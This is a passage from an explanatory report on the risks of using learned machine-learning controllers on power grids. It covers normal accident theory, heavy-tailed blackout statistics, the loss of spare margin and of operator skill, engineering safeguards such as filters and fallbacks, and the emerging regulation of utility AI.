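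### Limited understanding

Engineers understand the physics of power flow and pipelines very well. A large learned controller adds a part that follows no written rule, so engineers have to predict its behaviour mainly from tests. The tests are informative only if conditions in service resemble the test conditions.

Some agents cope with unfamiliar weather and demand. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained an agent on a single carefully chosen scenario. It then ran the 14-bus test grid for a week without failure in 965 of 1,000 scenarios. That is impressive for so little training, but 35 failures in 1,000 weeks would be nearly two a year, and every scenario used the same grid.

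Changes to the grid are a harder test for learned controllers. Van der Sar and colleagues trained agents without forced line disconnections. These agents completed 78.6 per cent of their runs when the lines stayed in service, but none when another program kept disconnecting lines. In those runs, they survived for an average of 4.7 per cent of the run.

Unfamiliarity does not explain most of that collapse, since agents that had trained with disconnections still averaged only 5.7 per cent survival, one percentage point more than agents that had not. More worryingly, the extra training reduced average survival on a grid with no forced disconnections from 87.3 to 57.9 per cent.

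*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) gives a somewhat more favourable picture of training with an opponent that disrupts the grid. The researchers trained each design five times, with and without the opponent. Training with the opponent lowered rewards, but the rewards varied much less across the five versions. This matters for retraining, because an operator would like the new version of a controller to behave much like the old one. However, similar rewards do not guarantee similar behaviour, since two agents can earn the same reward by switching different lines.

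The design of the neural network also affects how well an agent handles change. In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) trained networks to copy the choices of programs that search for the best action by simulation. The training data covered the 14-substation grid both intact and with one of six lines out of service. They tested the networks on the grid with one of two other lines out.

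They compared an ordinary neural network with two graph neural networks, which take the grid's connections into account directly. On familiar layouts, a graph network with a new way of representing the grid did best, the ordinary network came second, and a graph network with the usual representation came third. On unfamiliar layouts, both graph networks generalised better than the ordinary one. A company that tested only familiar layouts might therefore prefer the ordinary network to the usual graph network, even though the ordinary network adapts less well when the grid changes.

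de Jong and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual representation, which most earlier research on graph networks for this task had used. It includes the connections that exist now but leaves out those that a switching action could create, so it obscures the effects of the very actions that the network has to choose. Many separate research groups thus had the same blind spot, much as copies of one controller would.

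Conventional equipment can have these difficulties too, as the zone 3 relays did in 2003. Engineers can also test a learned controller in many thousands of simulated emergencies, which they could never do with a human operator. But an engineer who knows how a relay works can tell which untested conditions to worry about. With a large neural network, a good record in 10,000 tests is much weaker evidence about the next case if that case differs from all of them.

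### How learned software could make interactions visible

Perrow did not think that new technology always increases complexity. *Accidents, Normal* gives the jet engine as an example of a more linear design than the piston engine it replaced. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that his theory is too pessimistic about people's ability to deal with complexity.

Grids are also becoming more complex even without learned controllers. According to the American Public Power Association, the reliability regulator NERC reported in June 2026 that the North American grid had performed reliably the year before, with measurable improvements, while becoming more complex to operate. NERC also warned that new risks were reducing the margin for error, and called for the industry to get better at anticipating and modelling them, which learned software might help with.

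Alarm sorting is the simplest case. Kroposki (2025) notes in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* that ordinary weather can set off many alarms in a control room. Suppose a storm produces 1,000 alarms in an hour. That is one every 3.6 seconds, too many for an operator to investigate individually. If software groups them into 20 incidents, the operator has three minutes for each and is much more likely to notice that two incidents are connected.

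The sorting can also hide a connection. If the software groups 99 per cent of the alarms correctly, ten in every thousand will still be in the wrong group, and one of those may be the only sign of a separate fault. The operator would then see a tidy screen, with no hint that anything was missing. The 2003 alarm failure in Ohio showed how easily people assume that no alarms means no danger. Operators therefore need access to the original alarms, and a separate program should check that the sorter is still working.

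Better state estimates could give operators more direct information. A conventional state estimator needs enough measurements to calculate flows and voltages across the network. A learned model could use weather and past demand to estimate conditions where there are few sensors, such as on streets with many rooftop solar panels. The estimate would still be indirect and could be badly wrong on an unusual day, so operators would need to see how uncertain it was.

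Anomaly detection could find hidden failures before they combine with others. Software can compare each power plant's response to a small voltage change with the expected response, then flag the plants that differ. This would have been useful in Spain before the 2025 blackout, though a simple program could have checked the plants' reactive power, because the required value was known. Machine learning is more useful when no written standard defines normal behaviour, as with a pump whose vibration slowly changes over months.

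All three uses have an advantage over learned control because they send no commands to equipment. A monitoring tool can mislead operators, but it can form a feedback loop with 250 copies of itself only if people or other programs act on its output. It can reduce two signs of complexity, indirect information and limited understanding, while adding relatively little to the others.

The evidence for these benefits is still mostly argument and example. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, says that decision support based on machine learning can help operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. That is plausible, but it is a general claim, not a measurement of how many hidden faults operators found. A stronger test would be to replay recorded disturbances to operators with and without the software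 and compare how soon they identified the cause. The records from Ohio on 14 August 2003 would be good ones to use first.

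## Whether learned control uses up spare margin and operators' skill

A learned controller can work as intended and still leave a grid less prepared for trouble. If it relieves congestion, the owner can send more power through the same lines, which leaves less spare capacity when the controller fails. Spare capacity is a form of slack, so better control would then tighten coupling. Operators' skill is also a reserve, and it may decline if software makes most of the decisions that used to keep them in practice.

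### How a better tool can leave less room

Suppose two identical lines, each with a limit of 120 MW, carry power from a group of wind farms to a city. The N-1 rule allows only 120 MW in total, because one line may have to carry everything if the other fails. The owner installs a controller that can take 40 MW off the surviving line within a minute of a failure, by cutting the wind farms' output and discharging a battery in the city. If the line can tolerate an overload for that long, the owner could allow up to 160 MW in total.

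| Total flow allowed | Surviving line if the controller works | Surviving line if the controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | 80 MW (67% of its limit) | 120 MW (100%) |
| 140 MW | 100 MW (83%) | 140 MW (117%) |
| 160 MW | 120 MW (100%) | 160 MW (133%) |

If the owner keeps the flow at 120 MW, a working controller adds margin, and one that fails to act leaves the grid no worse off than before. At 160 MW, the same failure could make the city lose its second line as well. The controller is the same in every row, so the operating limit decides the outcome. That limit must apply to the total flow, because each line keeps its 120 MW rating and an owner could use up all the new margin while truthfully saying that no line's limit had changed.

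Congestion tools free capacity on power lines. Plans from TenneT's topology tool, for example, often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. Grid owners have a strong reason to use that capacity, because the tools save money mainly by letting cheap power through lines that would otherwise be full.

The argument is less convincing about what happens when a tool fails. If TenneT's planning software stopped, the switches would stay where they were, and operators would still have their shortlist of familiar plans. A controller that has to act after a fault is more dangerous to rely on, especially if it tends to fail when the lines do. If one of the two lines fails once a year and the controller independently fails one time in 100, a line and the controller would fail together about once a century. But if the storms that bring down lines also produced readings unlike the controller's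 training data, and it failed one time in five in those conditions, this would happen about once every five years.

### The heavy tail of blackout sizes

Whether owners really use up margin over the years is an empirical question. The best-known attempt to answer it starts from the sizes of past blackouts. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, bring together data from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. In all of them, blackout sizes roughly follow a power law over much of their range:

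share of blackouts larger than x ∝ 1 / x^α

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, used 22 years of records ending in 2006 to estimate α at 0.98 for the power lost in blackouts on the western grid. When α is close to 1, blackouts of more than 10,000 MW are about a tenth as common as those of more than 1,000 MW. If the probability instead fell exponentially, and blackouts over 1,000 MW averaged 2,000 MW, only about one in 8,000 of them would exceed 10,000 MW. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme events are this common.

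When blackout sizes have a heavy tail, rare large blackouts can contribute more to the expected loss than smaller ones. *Cascading failures*, a 2011 essay by Paul Hines and colleagues, illustrates this with a factory that makes an average of 50 defective parts a day, at a cost of $100 each. If the defects are independent, days with 100 or more contribute almost nothing to the expected loss. If their number follows a power law with the same average, those days contribute about $4,400 of the $5,000 expected daily loss. Carreras and colleagues found a similar pattern on the western grid, where blackouts of more than 1,000 MW carried more risk than medium-sized ones.

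The evidence is weaker for the eastern grid. Its figures for lost power failed a standard test of fit, scoring 0.04 when a good fit scores above about 0.1, but its figures for customers cut off passed. The largest blackouts are also so rare that correcting a few records can change the estimate.

A heavy tail doesn't show what caused it. Hines and colleagues' essay reports that the power law remains after researchers remove natural disasters from the data, so weather cannot explain all of it. But *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) finds an approximate power law in a local distribution network too. Such networks usually branch outwards from a substation, so an overload has few parallel lines to spread to. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026), another study of local networks, argues that the largest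 possible blackout has probably not happened yet.

### A load at which failures multiply

Dobson and colleagues attribute the heavy tail to cascades on grids that run close to a critical load. Their simplest model has 1,000 identical components, each of which fails when its load passes a limit. Every failure adds 0.04 per cent of that limit to the load on each component. The starting loads range evenly from some minimum up to the limit, so if L is the average load as a fraction of the limit, the range has a width of 2 − 2L. The number of further failures that each failure causes, on average, is

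λ = 1,000 × 0.0004 / (2 − 2L)

While λ is below 1, a single failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − λ) failures, counting itself.

| Average load | Further failures per failure (λ) | Average total from one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.67 | 3 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 78% | 0.91 | 11 |
| 80% | 1 | Limited only by the size of the grid |

Raising the load from 60 to 70 per cent adds one failure to the average total, while raising it from 75 to 78 per cent adds six. At 80 per cent, the critical load, the sizes of cascades follow a power law. At 90 per cent, λ is 2, and a small disturbance has an 80 per cent chance of bringing down all 1,000 components. In more realistic simulations, including one of a European grid with 1,000 buses, the average blackout also grows sharply beyond a certain load.

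Suppose a learned controller halves the load that each failure passes on. By the formula, a grid at 80 per cent load becomes much safer, because λ falls from 1 to 0.5. The critical load also rises to 90 per cent. If the owner uses this extra margin to raise the average load to 90 per cent, λ returns to 1 while the controller works and jumps to 2 if it stops.

### Why a grid might drift towards the critical load

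Dobson and colleagues suggest that economic pressure and engineers' responses to blackouts keep grids near the critical load. Fairley (2013), in *Blackouts Ahead on Our Unruly Power Grids*, describes the economic side as pressure on operators to accept higher and higher power levels in order to cut costs and raise returns. To test the idea, the researchers built a model called OPA, which repeats four steps:

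1. Demand rises slightly.
2. Lines fail at random, and the model changes the output of power plants to keep customers supplied if it can.
3. Each overloaded line fails with a set probability, and the model recalculates the flows until the failures stop.
4. If customers lost power, engineers raise the limits of the lines involved.

Rising demand gradually uses up a strong grid's margin, because a grid with few blackouts gets few upgrades. When a grid is weak, its frequent blackouts lead to upgrades that restore some margin. In one simulation, the average line settled at about 70 per cent of its limit. When the simulation also added power plants at a suitable pace, the sizes of its blackouts resembled those in North American records.

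The researchers then stopped overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded. This was meant to represent operators getting better at resolving overloads, which is also the purpose of learned topology control. Small cascades became rarer, as expected, but large ones became more common once the simulated grid had adjusted. Dobson and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up until a fire that escapes becomes huge.

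This result is the best support for the claim that better control can raise the risk of a large blackout, but it depends on an assumption that engineers strengthen lines only after customers lose power. Under that assumption, preventing small blackouts also prevents upgrades. Real planners respond to near misses too. If a learned tool recorded every overload it resolved, and planners strengthened the lines where these overloads became more frequent, much of the effect might disappear.

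OPA also assumes that voltages stay uniform, so it could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout, and it ignores the timing of events. It depends on demand continuing to rise. Dobson and colleagues considered that a safe assumption for North America in 2007, but US demand then barely grew for more than a decade. They acknowledge that nobody knows how close real grids are to the balance the model predicts.

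### Rival explanations

Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, questioned the theory because they found more long gaps between blackouts than random timing would produce, and a seasonal pattern. Carreras and colleagues replied that the times between blackouts reflect what triggers them, not how far failures then spread, and that random triggers fit the data if their average rate changes slowly.

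The reply is sound, but the same study gives only modest support to another prediction. If each blackout leads to upgrades that affect later ones, blackout sizes should be correlated over long periods. The eastern grid showed mild long-term correlation, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means none, and the western grid showed almost none, at about 0.5. However, the power law for lost power fits the western data better.

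Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, offer the simpler explanation that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. In their model, the power plants serving a large city are spread across the network, and a blackout occurs when failing lines split it into parts. For example, one large city might have nearly all the demand in a network of six places, with lines normally running at up to 90 per cent of their emergency limits. If a cascade cuts off two of the other places, the city loses 0.9 × 2/6, or 30 per cent, of its supply. A city twice as large would lose twice as much power in the same cascade.

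Simulations of the German grid partly support this explanation, although the network was too small to produce the full power law. Even with lines at up to 90 per cent of their emergency limits, 90 per cent of the blackouts involved only one split, whereas we would expect many small steps under Dobson and colleagues' simplest model. In *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks*, Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026) extend the city-size explanation to road traffic and other networks, and note that researchers still disagree on the cause.

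For learned control, the two theories differ mainly in how sharply risk rises with load. In Nesti and colleagues' model, the frequency of very large blackouts is proportional to the loading limit raised to the power α, if cascades otherwise take the same course. With their value of 1.37 for α, lowering the limit from 90 to 70 per cent would make such blackouts about 29 per cent rarer (0.7/0.9 to the power of 1.37 is 0.71). This benefit is modest compared with the effect of moving away from a critical load. Nesti and colleagues therefore suggest that helping customers get through blackouts, for instance with local generation and storage, may do more good than upgrading the network.

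Both theories concern coupling more than interactive complexity. In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues take the power law as a sign that blackouts behave as a complex dynamical system. Perrow uses a different sense of complexity, which involves hidden links between components. The 1,000-component model has no such links, and its one rule for passing on load is easy to understand. It produces enormous cascades because it has too little slack.

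### Does the size of the grid matter?

Mazur and Metcalfe compared three US grids in 2012 and found no relationship between size and reliability, although large grids might be expected to be less reliable than small ones if they are prone to system accidents. They concluded that Perrow's theory does not accurately predict how power grids perform.

Their data covered only 2007 to 2010, which is too short a period to test a theory about rare accidents. If a blackout like the one in 2003 happens about once in 40 years, roughly the gap between it and the 1965 blackout, any four-year period has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. The sample of three grids was also very small. Chance alone would rank three grids in exact order of size one time in six, so even a perfect match would have been weak evidence for Perrow's theory.

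Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014), in *Does size matter?*, used OPA to compare a 1,600-node network with 16 separate 100-node networks. The small networks had more blackouts because they could not import power from one another, but only the large network had a heavy tail. The researchers assumed that a blackout's cost grows with the square of its size, and found that the best network size depends on how reliable the lines are. It was about 330 nodes when an overloaded line had a 3.7 per cent chance of failing. When the chance was 0.9 per cent, a fitted curve put the best size at about 1,900 nodes, larger than any network they simulated.

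In the model, control that makes overloads less dangerous therefore allows a larger grid to operate at the same risk. This repeats the argument about margin, with grid size in place of flow. Mazur and Metcalfe did not find the model's advantage for large grids in ordinary years, but their data could not have tested its prediction about rare, very large blackouts.

### How California's operators kept the lights on

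None of these models includes skilled control-room staff, who are central to high-reliability theory. The theory holds that some organisations run hazardous systems with very few accidents because of how their staff train, communicate and back each other up. Roe and Schulman applied it to California's grid operator, whose control room they studied between 2001 and 2006. The state had recently divided control of its grid among many companies with competing interests. In *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures*, Schulman, Roe and colleagues (2004) ask how such companies can together provide reliable service without a single chain of command.

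De Bruijne and van Eeten, in *Systems that Should Have Failed*, use the same fieldwork to describe the electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. They count 125 days when operating reserves fell to 1.5 per cent, but the operator imposed rolling blackouts on only eight days, for 27 hours in total. Customers lost no more energy than all the state's homes would use in an hour, a loss within the normal range for the utilities that had run the grid before.

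Operators achieved this largely by improvising. Many old procedures no longer worked, so staff experimented on the live grid, made informal deals with other companies and relied on experience to find options that nobody had planned. Perrow thought a complex system needs local, flexible decisions like these. De Bruijne and van Eeten argue that both his theory and high-reliability theory would have predicted worse results.

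The operators' success came with more line overloads and rule violations, and the organisation gradually redefined its reliability standards to fit the new conditions. People had moved the operating limit without any new software, relying on skill in place of some of the margin. The outage record is also weak evidence of how close the grid came to a much larger blackout, because a heavy-tailed risk can stay hidden for years.

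California's later experience with new software is closer to learned control. Schulman's slides for a NASA workshop quote control-room staff on MRTU, a new system for running the state's electricity market and scheduling power plants. It used conventional optimisation, not machine learning. One comment was that it "squeezes every megawatt out of the system", leaving only reserves to help with. Staff also ended up watching the software, which should have freed their attention for other work. Project managers had assumed that control-room staff would cope, as they had before. Staff said that they did, but that doing so took too much of their attention for too long.

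According to these comments, the software used spare capacity that operators had relied on for improvising, and its introduction also required them to improvise more. These are a few selected comments, though, and they don't show that the software made blackouts more likely.

### What happens to skill when software makes the routine choices

Suppose an operator makes 200 decisions a year about congestion, and a learned tool starts making 95 per cent of them. The operator is left with ten, fewer than one a month, and they are probably the ones the tool could not handle. The job becomes harder, and operators lose the practice that prepared them for it.

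Skill can also disappear when people retire. Colonial was losing the staff who could run its pipeline by hand, and its regulator said the company had never tested manual operation. Grid operators still get some practice dispatching plants by hand because automatic generation control quite often suspends itself. A more dependable replacement would cause less trouble from day to day, but it would also give operators less practice for when it failed.

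The loss of skill matters most for slower decisions such as dispatch, congestion management and pipeline scheduling. Operators have never chosen which customers to disconnect every tenth of a second, so they have no skill at this for a learned load-shedding controller to erode. In slower work, advisory mode preserves some skill because people still make the choice. But judging proposed plans is a different skill from devising one when none is offered, and California's operators needed the latter.

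Software can also help people learn. A simulator lets operators practise every month for a blackout like Ohio's, which they may never face in their careers. Researchers could also use simulators to measure any loss of skill. Two groups of operators could work for several months, one with the learned tool and one without it, and then face the same simulated emergency without the tool. Researchers could compare how many workable options each group found and how long each took.

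A simpler precaution is to switch the tool off regularly and have people do its job. For congestion, NESO estimates yearly savings of £25 million to £75 million. If the savings accrue evenly through the year, switching the tool off for one day a month would cost about £0.8 million to £2.5 million a year. The practice days would also test the spare margin, because an owner who could not safely switch the tool off on a mild day would know the grid had come to depend on it.

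## Limits on what a learned controller may do

An owner has to decide whether to install a learned controller and how much it may do while it is on, and also has to plan for days without it.

### When to refuse a controller

According to *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow argued that society should abandon complex, tightly coupled systems that could cause a catastrophe, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be more linear and loosely coupled. He meant systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas of land.

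A long blackout in freezing weather could kill hundreds, but nobody can abandon the grid. A learned controller is much easier to give up, because few grids have ever had one and refusing it means forgoing only its advantage over conventional control. That advantage can be small, and sometimes conventional control performs better. On the 14-substation test grid, greedy search did slightly better than the best learned agent.

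Perrow's reasoning counts most heavily against a controller that can disconnect customers over a large area, acts before anyone can step in, and responds in ways that engineers cannot predict. Huang and colleagues' load-shedding controller for a simulated Texas grid nearly fits this description. Each command could shed up to a fifth of the original demand at every point it controlled, so without a cap on the total, five commands in a row could disconnect everyone at those points within half a second. An owner could restrict it to smaller cuts at fewer points, or redesign it to be more like Cui and colleagues' frequency controller, which has one input and a response that can be plotted on a graph.

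Perrow also observed that designers sometimes accept complex interactions to gain efficiency. His example is nuclear reactors, where Canadian designs are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. By the same reasoning, a small saving in fuel or congestion costs is a weak argument for a controller that could black out a region. The argument would be much stronger for a controller that could prevent blackouts, and refusing to use it would also carry a risk.

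Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, rate both risks. Their white paper for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, includes these three uses:

| Use of AI | Harm if an attack or fault corrupts the AI | Harm if the utility does without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults on the grid | Moderate to high | High |
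| Controlling the grid autonomously | Highest | Moderate |

Autonomous control is the only one of the three for which corrupted AI looks clearly worse than no AI. The ratings are Stewart and colleagues' own judgements of how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is, and they warn that the ratings will vary between utilities. Even so, the ratings support using AI to find faults long before letting it operate circuit breakers.

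### Six engineering limits

An owner who does install a learned controller can restrict it in several ways, and each one changes something on Perrow's lists.

| Limit | How it works | What it changes in Perrow's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory mode | A person approves each action | Adds delay and puts a person in the feedback loop |
| Simulation before action | Ordinary software calculates the effect of each proposal | Partly makes up for limited understanding |
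| Filter | A separate device blocks commands outside fixed bounds | Limits how strongly the controller can affect other controls |
| Rate limit | The output can change only so fast | Adds delay |
| Varied controllers | Different sites use different designs | Weakens a common-mode connection |
| Fallback | Conventional control takes over when something looks wrong | Adds a substitute |

**Advisory mode** works only if the operator has the time and a reason to disagree. Stewart and colleagues cite a warning from the reliability regulator NERC that people often assume AI reasons as they do. An operator who assumes this will expect the software to notice whatever a colleague would.

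One proposal is to run a new tool alongside operators for some months without acting on its advice. The tool would then make recommendations for people to approve, and could take over specific functions once it had met clear criteria, such as being right 99 per cent of the time. The sequence is sensible, but that figure is a poor criterion by itself. If emergencies make up 1 per cent of cases, a tool that gets every ordinary case right and every emergency wrong will score 99 per cent. Engineers would need to score emergencies separately. Few are likely to occur during a trial, so most would have to come from recordings or simulations.

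Simulating each proposal catches many bad actions without anyone having to understand the neural network that produced them. But Stewart and colleagues put the combined inaccuracy of grid simulations at around 10 per cent. If a line's true load can be 10 per cent higher than calculated, a proposal that seems to leave the line at 95 per cent of its limit could leave it at 104.5 per cent. To be safe, the software would have to reject any proposal with a simulated load above about 91 per cent of the limit, which would also rule out some harmless actions.

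Two controllers' actions can also pass this test separately but overload a line when combined. Suppose a line has room for another 40 MW and each controller proposes an action that would add 30 MW. Each simulation assumes that the other controller does nothing, so both proposals pass and the line ends up 20 MW over its limit. A shared checker that took the proposals one at a time would prevent this. However, every controller would then depend on the same model of the grid, and if that model were outdated, as MISO's was in 2003, all their checks would be unreliable.

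**A filter** can limit a learned controller without a model of the grid. Suppose the controller runs a 100 MW battery, and the filter keeps the battery between 40 MW of charging and 40 MW of discharging. The worst possible error is 80 MW, when the battery charges at its limit but should be discharging at its limit. Without knowing anything about the neural network, an engineer can calculate that this error would shift the frequency by only 0.04 Hz on a grid that responds with 2,000 MW per hertz.

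But fifty such batteries could be wrong by 4,000 MW at once. By the same arithmetic, that would shift the frequency by 2 Hz, enough to make many 50 Hz grids cut off customers, even though every filter had worked correctly. The grid operator would therefore need to limit the batteries' combined output as well as each battery's.

A filter can also block the right action. In dry, windy weather, some California utilities cut off power to keep their lines from starting wildfires. A filter that never let software disconnect customers would prevent it from making these shutoffs, so staff need an override that is hard to use by accident.

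**A rate limit** gives other equipment time to respond to a mistake. If the battery's output can change by only 10 MW per second, it takes 8 seconds to go from 40 MW of charging to 40 MW of discharging. The disadvantage is that the battery cannot follow fast swings in frequency. For a smooth swing in output between −A and +A:

shortest swing the battery can follow = 2π·A / rate limit

With A at 40 MW, this is about 25 seconds. During faster swings the battery responds late and can strengthen an oscillation it should damp. A rate limit is even less suitable for emergency load shedding. Voltages may have to recover within 1.5 seconds, and a limit slow enough for a person to step in would make the controller shed load too late. A cap on the total demand the controller may disconnect suits load shedding better.

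**Varied controllers** help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose three controllers vote on each action, and each is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 decisions. But if half of each controller's errors come from a gap in the simulator used to train all three, the majority will be wrong about once in 200. Buying from three vendors does not help much if they all used the same simulator.

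Different controllers may also interfere with each other. Stewart and colleagues cite a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that decisions can become misaligned when only some grid operators have help from AI.

One recommendation is that a fallback take over whenever the AI's output leaves its expected range or the model's reported confidence is low, much as an autopilot hands control back to the pilots. But a neural network can be wrong with high confidence, and if its output is also within the expected range, the fallback won't take over.

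The handover can also disturb the grid. If the battery is discharging at 40 MW when the learned controller fails, and the conventional controller would set it to 10 MW, its output will drop by 30 MW at once. Engineers can avoid this by making the conventional controller start from the current output and adjust it gradually. The grid must also have enough spare margin to run on the conventional controller, and the owner may have already used that margin.

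### Sagan's objection to adding safeguards

The argument against adopting all six limits, which a cautious engineer might want, comes from Scott Sagan, the critic of redundancy in nuclear defence. According to *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan explored a link between system accidents and both redundancy and safety devices. Three Mile Island fits the pattern, since one of the four failures there was in a new safety device.

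Every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. A controller and one safeguard form one pair of parts. Six safeguards bring the total to seven parts, which form 21 pairs, since n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Most of these pairs will never cause trouble, but someone has to check them.

Two sensible precautions could interact badly even if each works as intended. Some utilities use what Stewart and colleagues call a "watchdog", a program that monitors an AI system's input data and processing time and raises an alert if something seems wrong. An owner might also connect the watchdog to the fallback. When the grid is under stress, more of the controller's proposals will fail the simulation test, so the controller will take longer to find an acceptable one. The watchdog could treat the delay as a fault and switch to conventional control in the middle of the emergency.

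The best reply to Sagan is that some safeguards add much less complexity than others. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by a working group of control-equipment suppliers, describes a method engineers developed for certain extremely high-impact systems. The control software had become too large for anyone to prove that it would always behave correctly. By some estimates, such proofs become impractical beyond about 20,000 lines of code. The engineers therefore wrapped the complex device in a simple logic device that they could test fully.

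The battery filter could be a device of this kind. A command is below, inside or above the permitted range, and an engineer can test all three cases in an afternoon. If the filter has its own power supply and no update to the neural network can change it, it adds very few new links. But a second neural network that supervises the first may share its data and blind spots, and someone has to predict how the two will behave together. A built-in mathematical guarantee, like the one in Cui and colleagues' frequency controller, requires no added device.

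The reply has a limit, though, because testing a simple safeguard shows only that it will do what its settings require. Engineers still have to study the grid to find out whether the settings are right. The zone 3 relays of 2003 were simple, testable devices that worked as designed, but their settings were wrong for the conditions that day. On balance, Sagan's objection is a good reason to prefer a few simple, independent limits to many clever ones, but not a good reason to have no limits.

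### Where suppliers, laboratories and operators draw the line

The suppliers' working group met under the International Society of Automation (ISA), but the briefing is not an official ISA position. Participants came from companies such as ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric, as well as from NERC and Idaho National Laboratory. They propose a "bright line" that separates generative AI, such as language models, from other machine learning:

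| Importance of the controlled system | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest: misoperation could cause a cascading outage | Advises, and a person decides | May act by itself |
| Middle | Advises, and a person decides | May act by itself |
| Lowest | May take limited actions by itself | May act by itself |

Nearly all the learned controllers proposed for grids and pipelines belong in the right-hand column, so these criteria would allow them to run even the most critical systems if they passed testing. The group's reason is that machine learning can be deterministic (the same input always produces the same output), so engineers can test it.

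This puts the line in the wrong place, because a deterministic controller can still be impossible to test fully. The Texas load-shedding controller reads 726 values, and even if each could only be high or low, there would be more than 10²¹⁸ combinations. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* also says that machine learning can keep adjusting itself in use, so the same input may not produce the same output next month.

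In one of the briefing's own fictional examples, a machine-learning forecast overstates how much power an electric-car charging station can safely draw. An operator follows it, and the local line overloads and disconnects. The forecast did not come from generative AI, so the bright line would not have prevented the failure. According to the briefing, checks against live SCADA data would have warned the operator sooner. It would be better to base a limit on how much damage is possible and how thoroughly people can examine the controller beforehand than on the type of AI.

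Stewart and colleagues recommend matching human oversight to the consequences of an error, so that AI could send customers messages about power cuts by itself but would need supervision to control a breaker on the transmission grid. They also recommend a simple rule-based check on the AI's proposals, but add that utilities can relax such checks as trust increases. Such a check takes very little effort to keep, and relaxing it is risky. If it has blocked nothing for three years, it may be unnecessary, or the rare event it is meant to catch may not have happened yet.

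Grid operators are mostly cautious. After a conference on AI in October 2026, PJM's chief strategy officer wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026), "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". He added that the operator's discretion was more important than ever. He suggested uses such as forecasting, planning outages, assessing the condition of transformers and training operators. PJM already uses an AI tool to review applications from developers who want to connect new power plants. ERCOT also presents machine learning as support for its operators.

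PJM's statement describes its current intentions and does not bind it. It also covers only PJM's own operations, so the owner of a battery on PJM's grid might still install a learned controller. Intentions can also change gradually. In a speculative story in the suppliers' briefing, nobody makes a reckless decision, but operators find an AI tool helpful, come to depend on it, and finally let it control breakers because it is faster than they are and makes fewer mistakes.

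### What the rules require

Few binding rules specifically address learned controllers. Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the US electricity sector had no widespread regulation of AI, and that existing reliability standards were not fully equipped for its risks. They found no standard way to test whether an AI system is safe to use on a grid. In 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI in grid operations, but it is advisory and carries no penalties.

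Existing rules still apply when a controller is learned. A grid operator must follow the N-1 rule even if a neural network advises otherwise, and a US company that runs a liquid pipeline must still test its communication plan for manual operation every year. But the rules have gaps. According to the suppliers' briefing, regulators' rules typically bind the owners and operators of equipment, not the companies that supply it. Smaller utilities face less regulation than large ones, and according to Stewart and colleagues they often lack the bargaining power to make vendors change a product. If an AI-enabled device causes an accident, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator is liable.

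New York has started by finding out what AI its utilities use. On 17 September 2026, its regulators launched an audit of AI at gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The News International, in *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), writes that utilities will have to report on their AI twice a year and calls the measure one of the first of its kind in the country. The uses King (2026) mentions in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* are inspecting facilities, modelling outages and customer service, all far from direct control.

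Regular reports could also correct a bias that Perrow saw in accident investigations. If investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, but nobody looks at the plants that had both and no accident. If every utility reports which software it uses, investigators can check whether other utilities ran the same controller safely, and look for what differed.

### Reconstructing what a controller did

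Reports and investigations depend on good records, but there is little evidence about the records utilities keep. The claim that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's decisions is the opinion of one expert interviewed for *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), not a survey result. New York's audit could show whether it is right.

The EU's AI Act includes duties for AI used as a safety component in energy supply. Piernot argues more generally, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation has a legal duty, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence it needs to explain a decision. A utility that rents its controller from a vendor could easily be in this position.

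The controller's readings would take little space to store. If the Texas controller saved all 726 readings ten times a second, at 4 bytes each, it would produce about 2.5 gigabytes a day, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The utility would also need to keep each version of the neural network, every command the network issued, and a note of any command that a filter blocked or changed. The utility could require all this in its contract with the vendor.

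With those records, investigators could establish what the controller read and what it did. Finding out why would be harder, but they could run a saved network again, changing one reading at a time to see which changes would have led to a different command. This would not fully explain the network's behaviour, and it could easily miss readings that matter only in combination. Investigators would still learn more than by asking a tired operator to remember a decision made in seconds.
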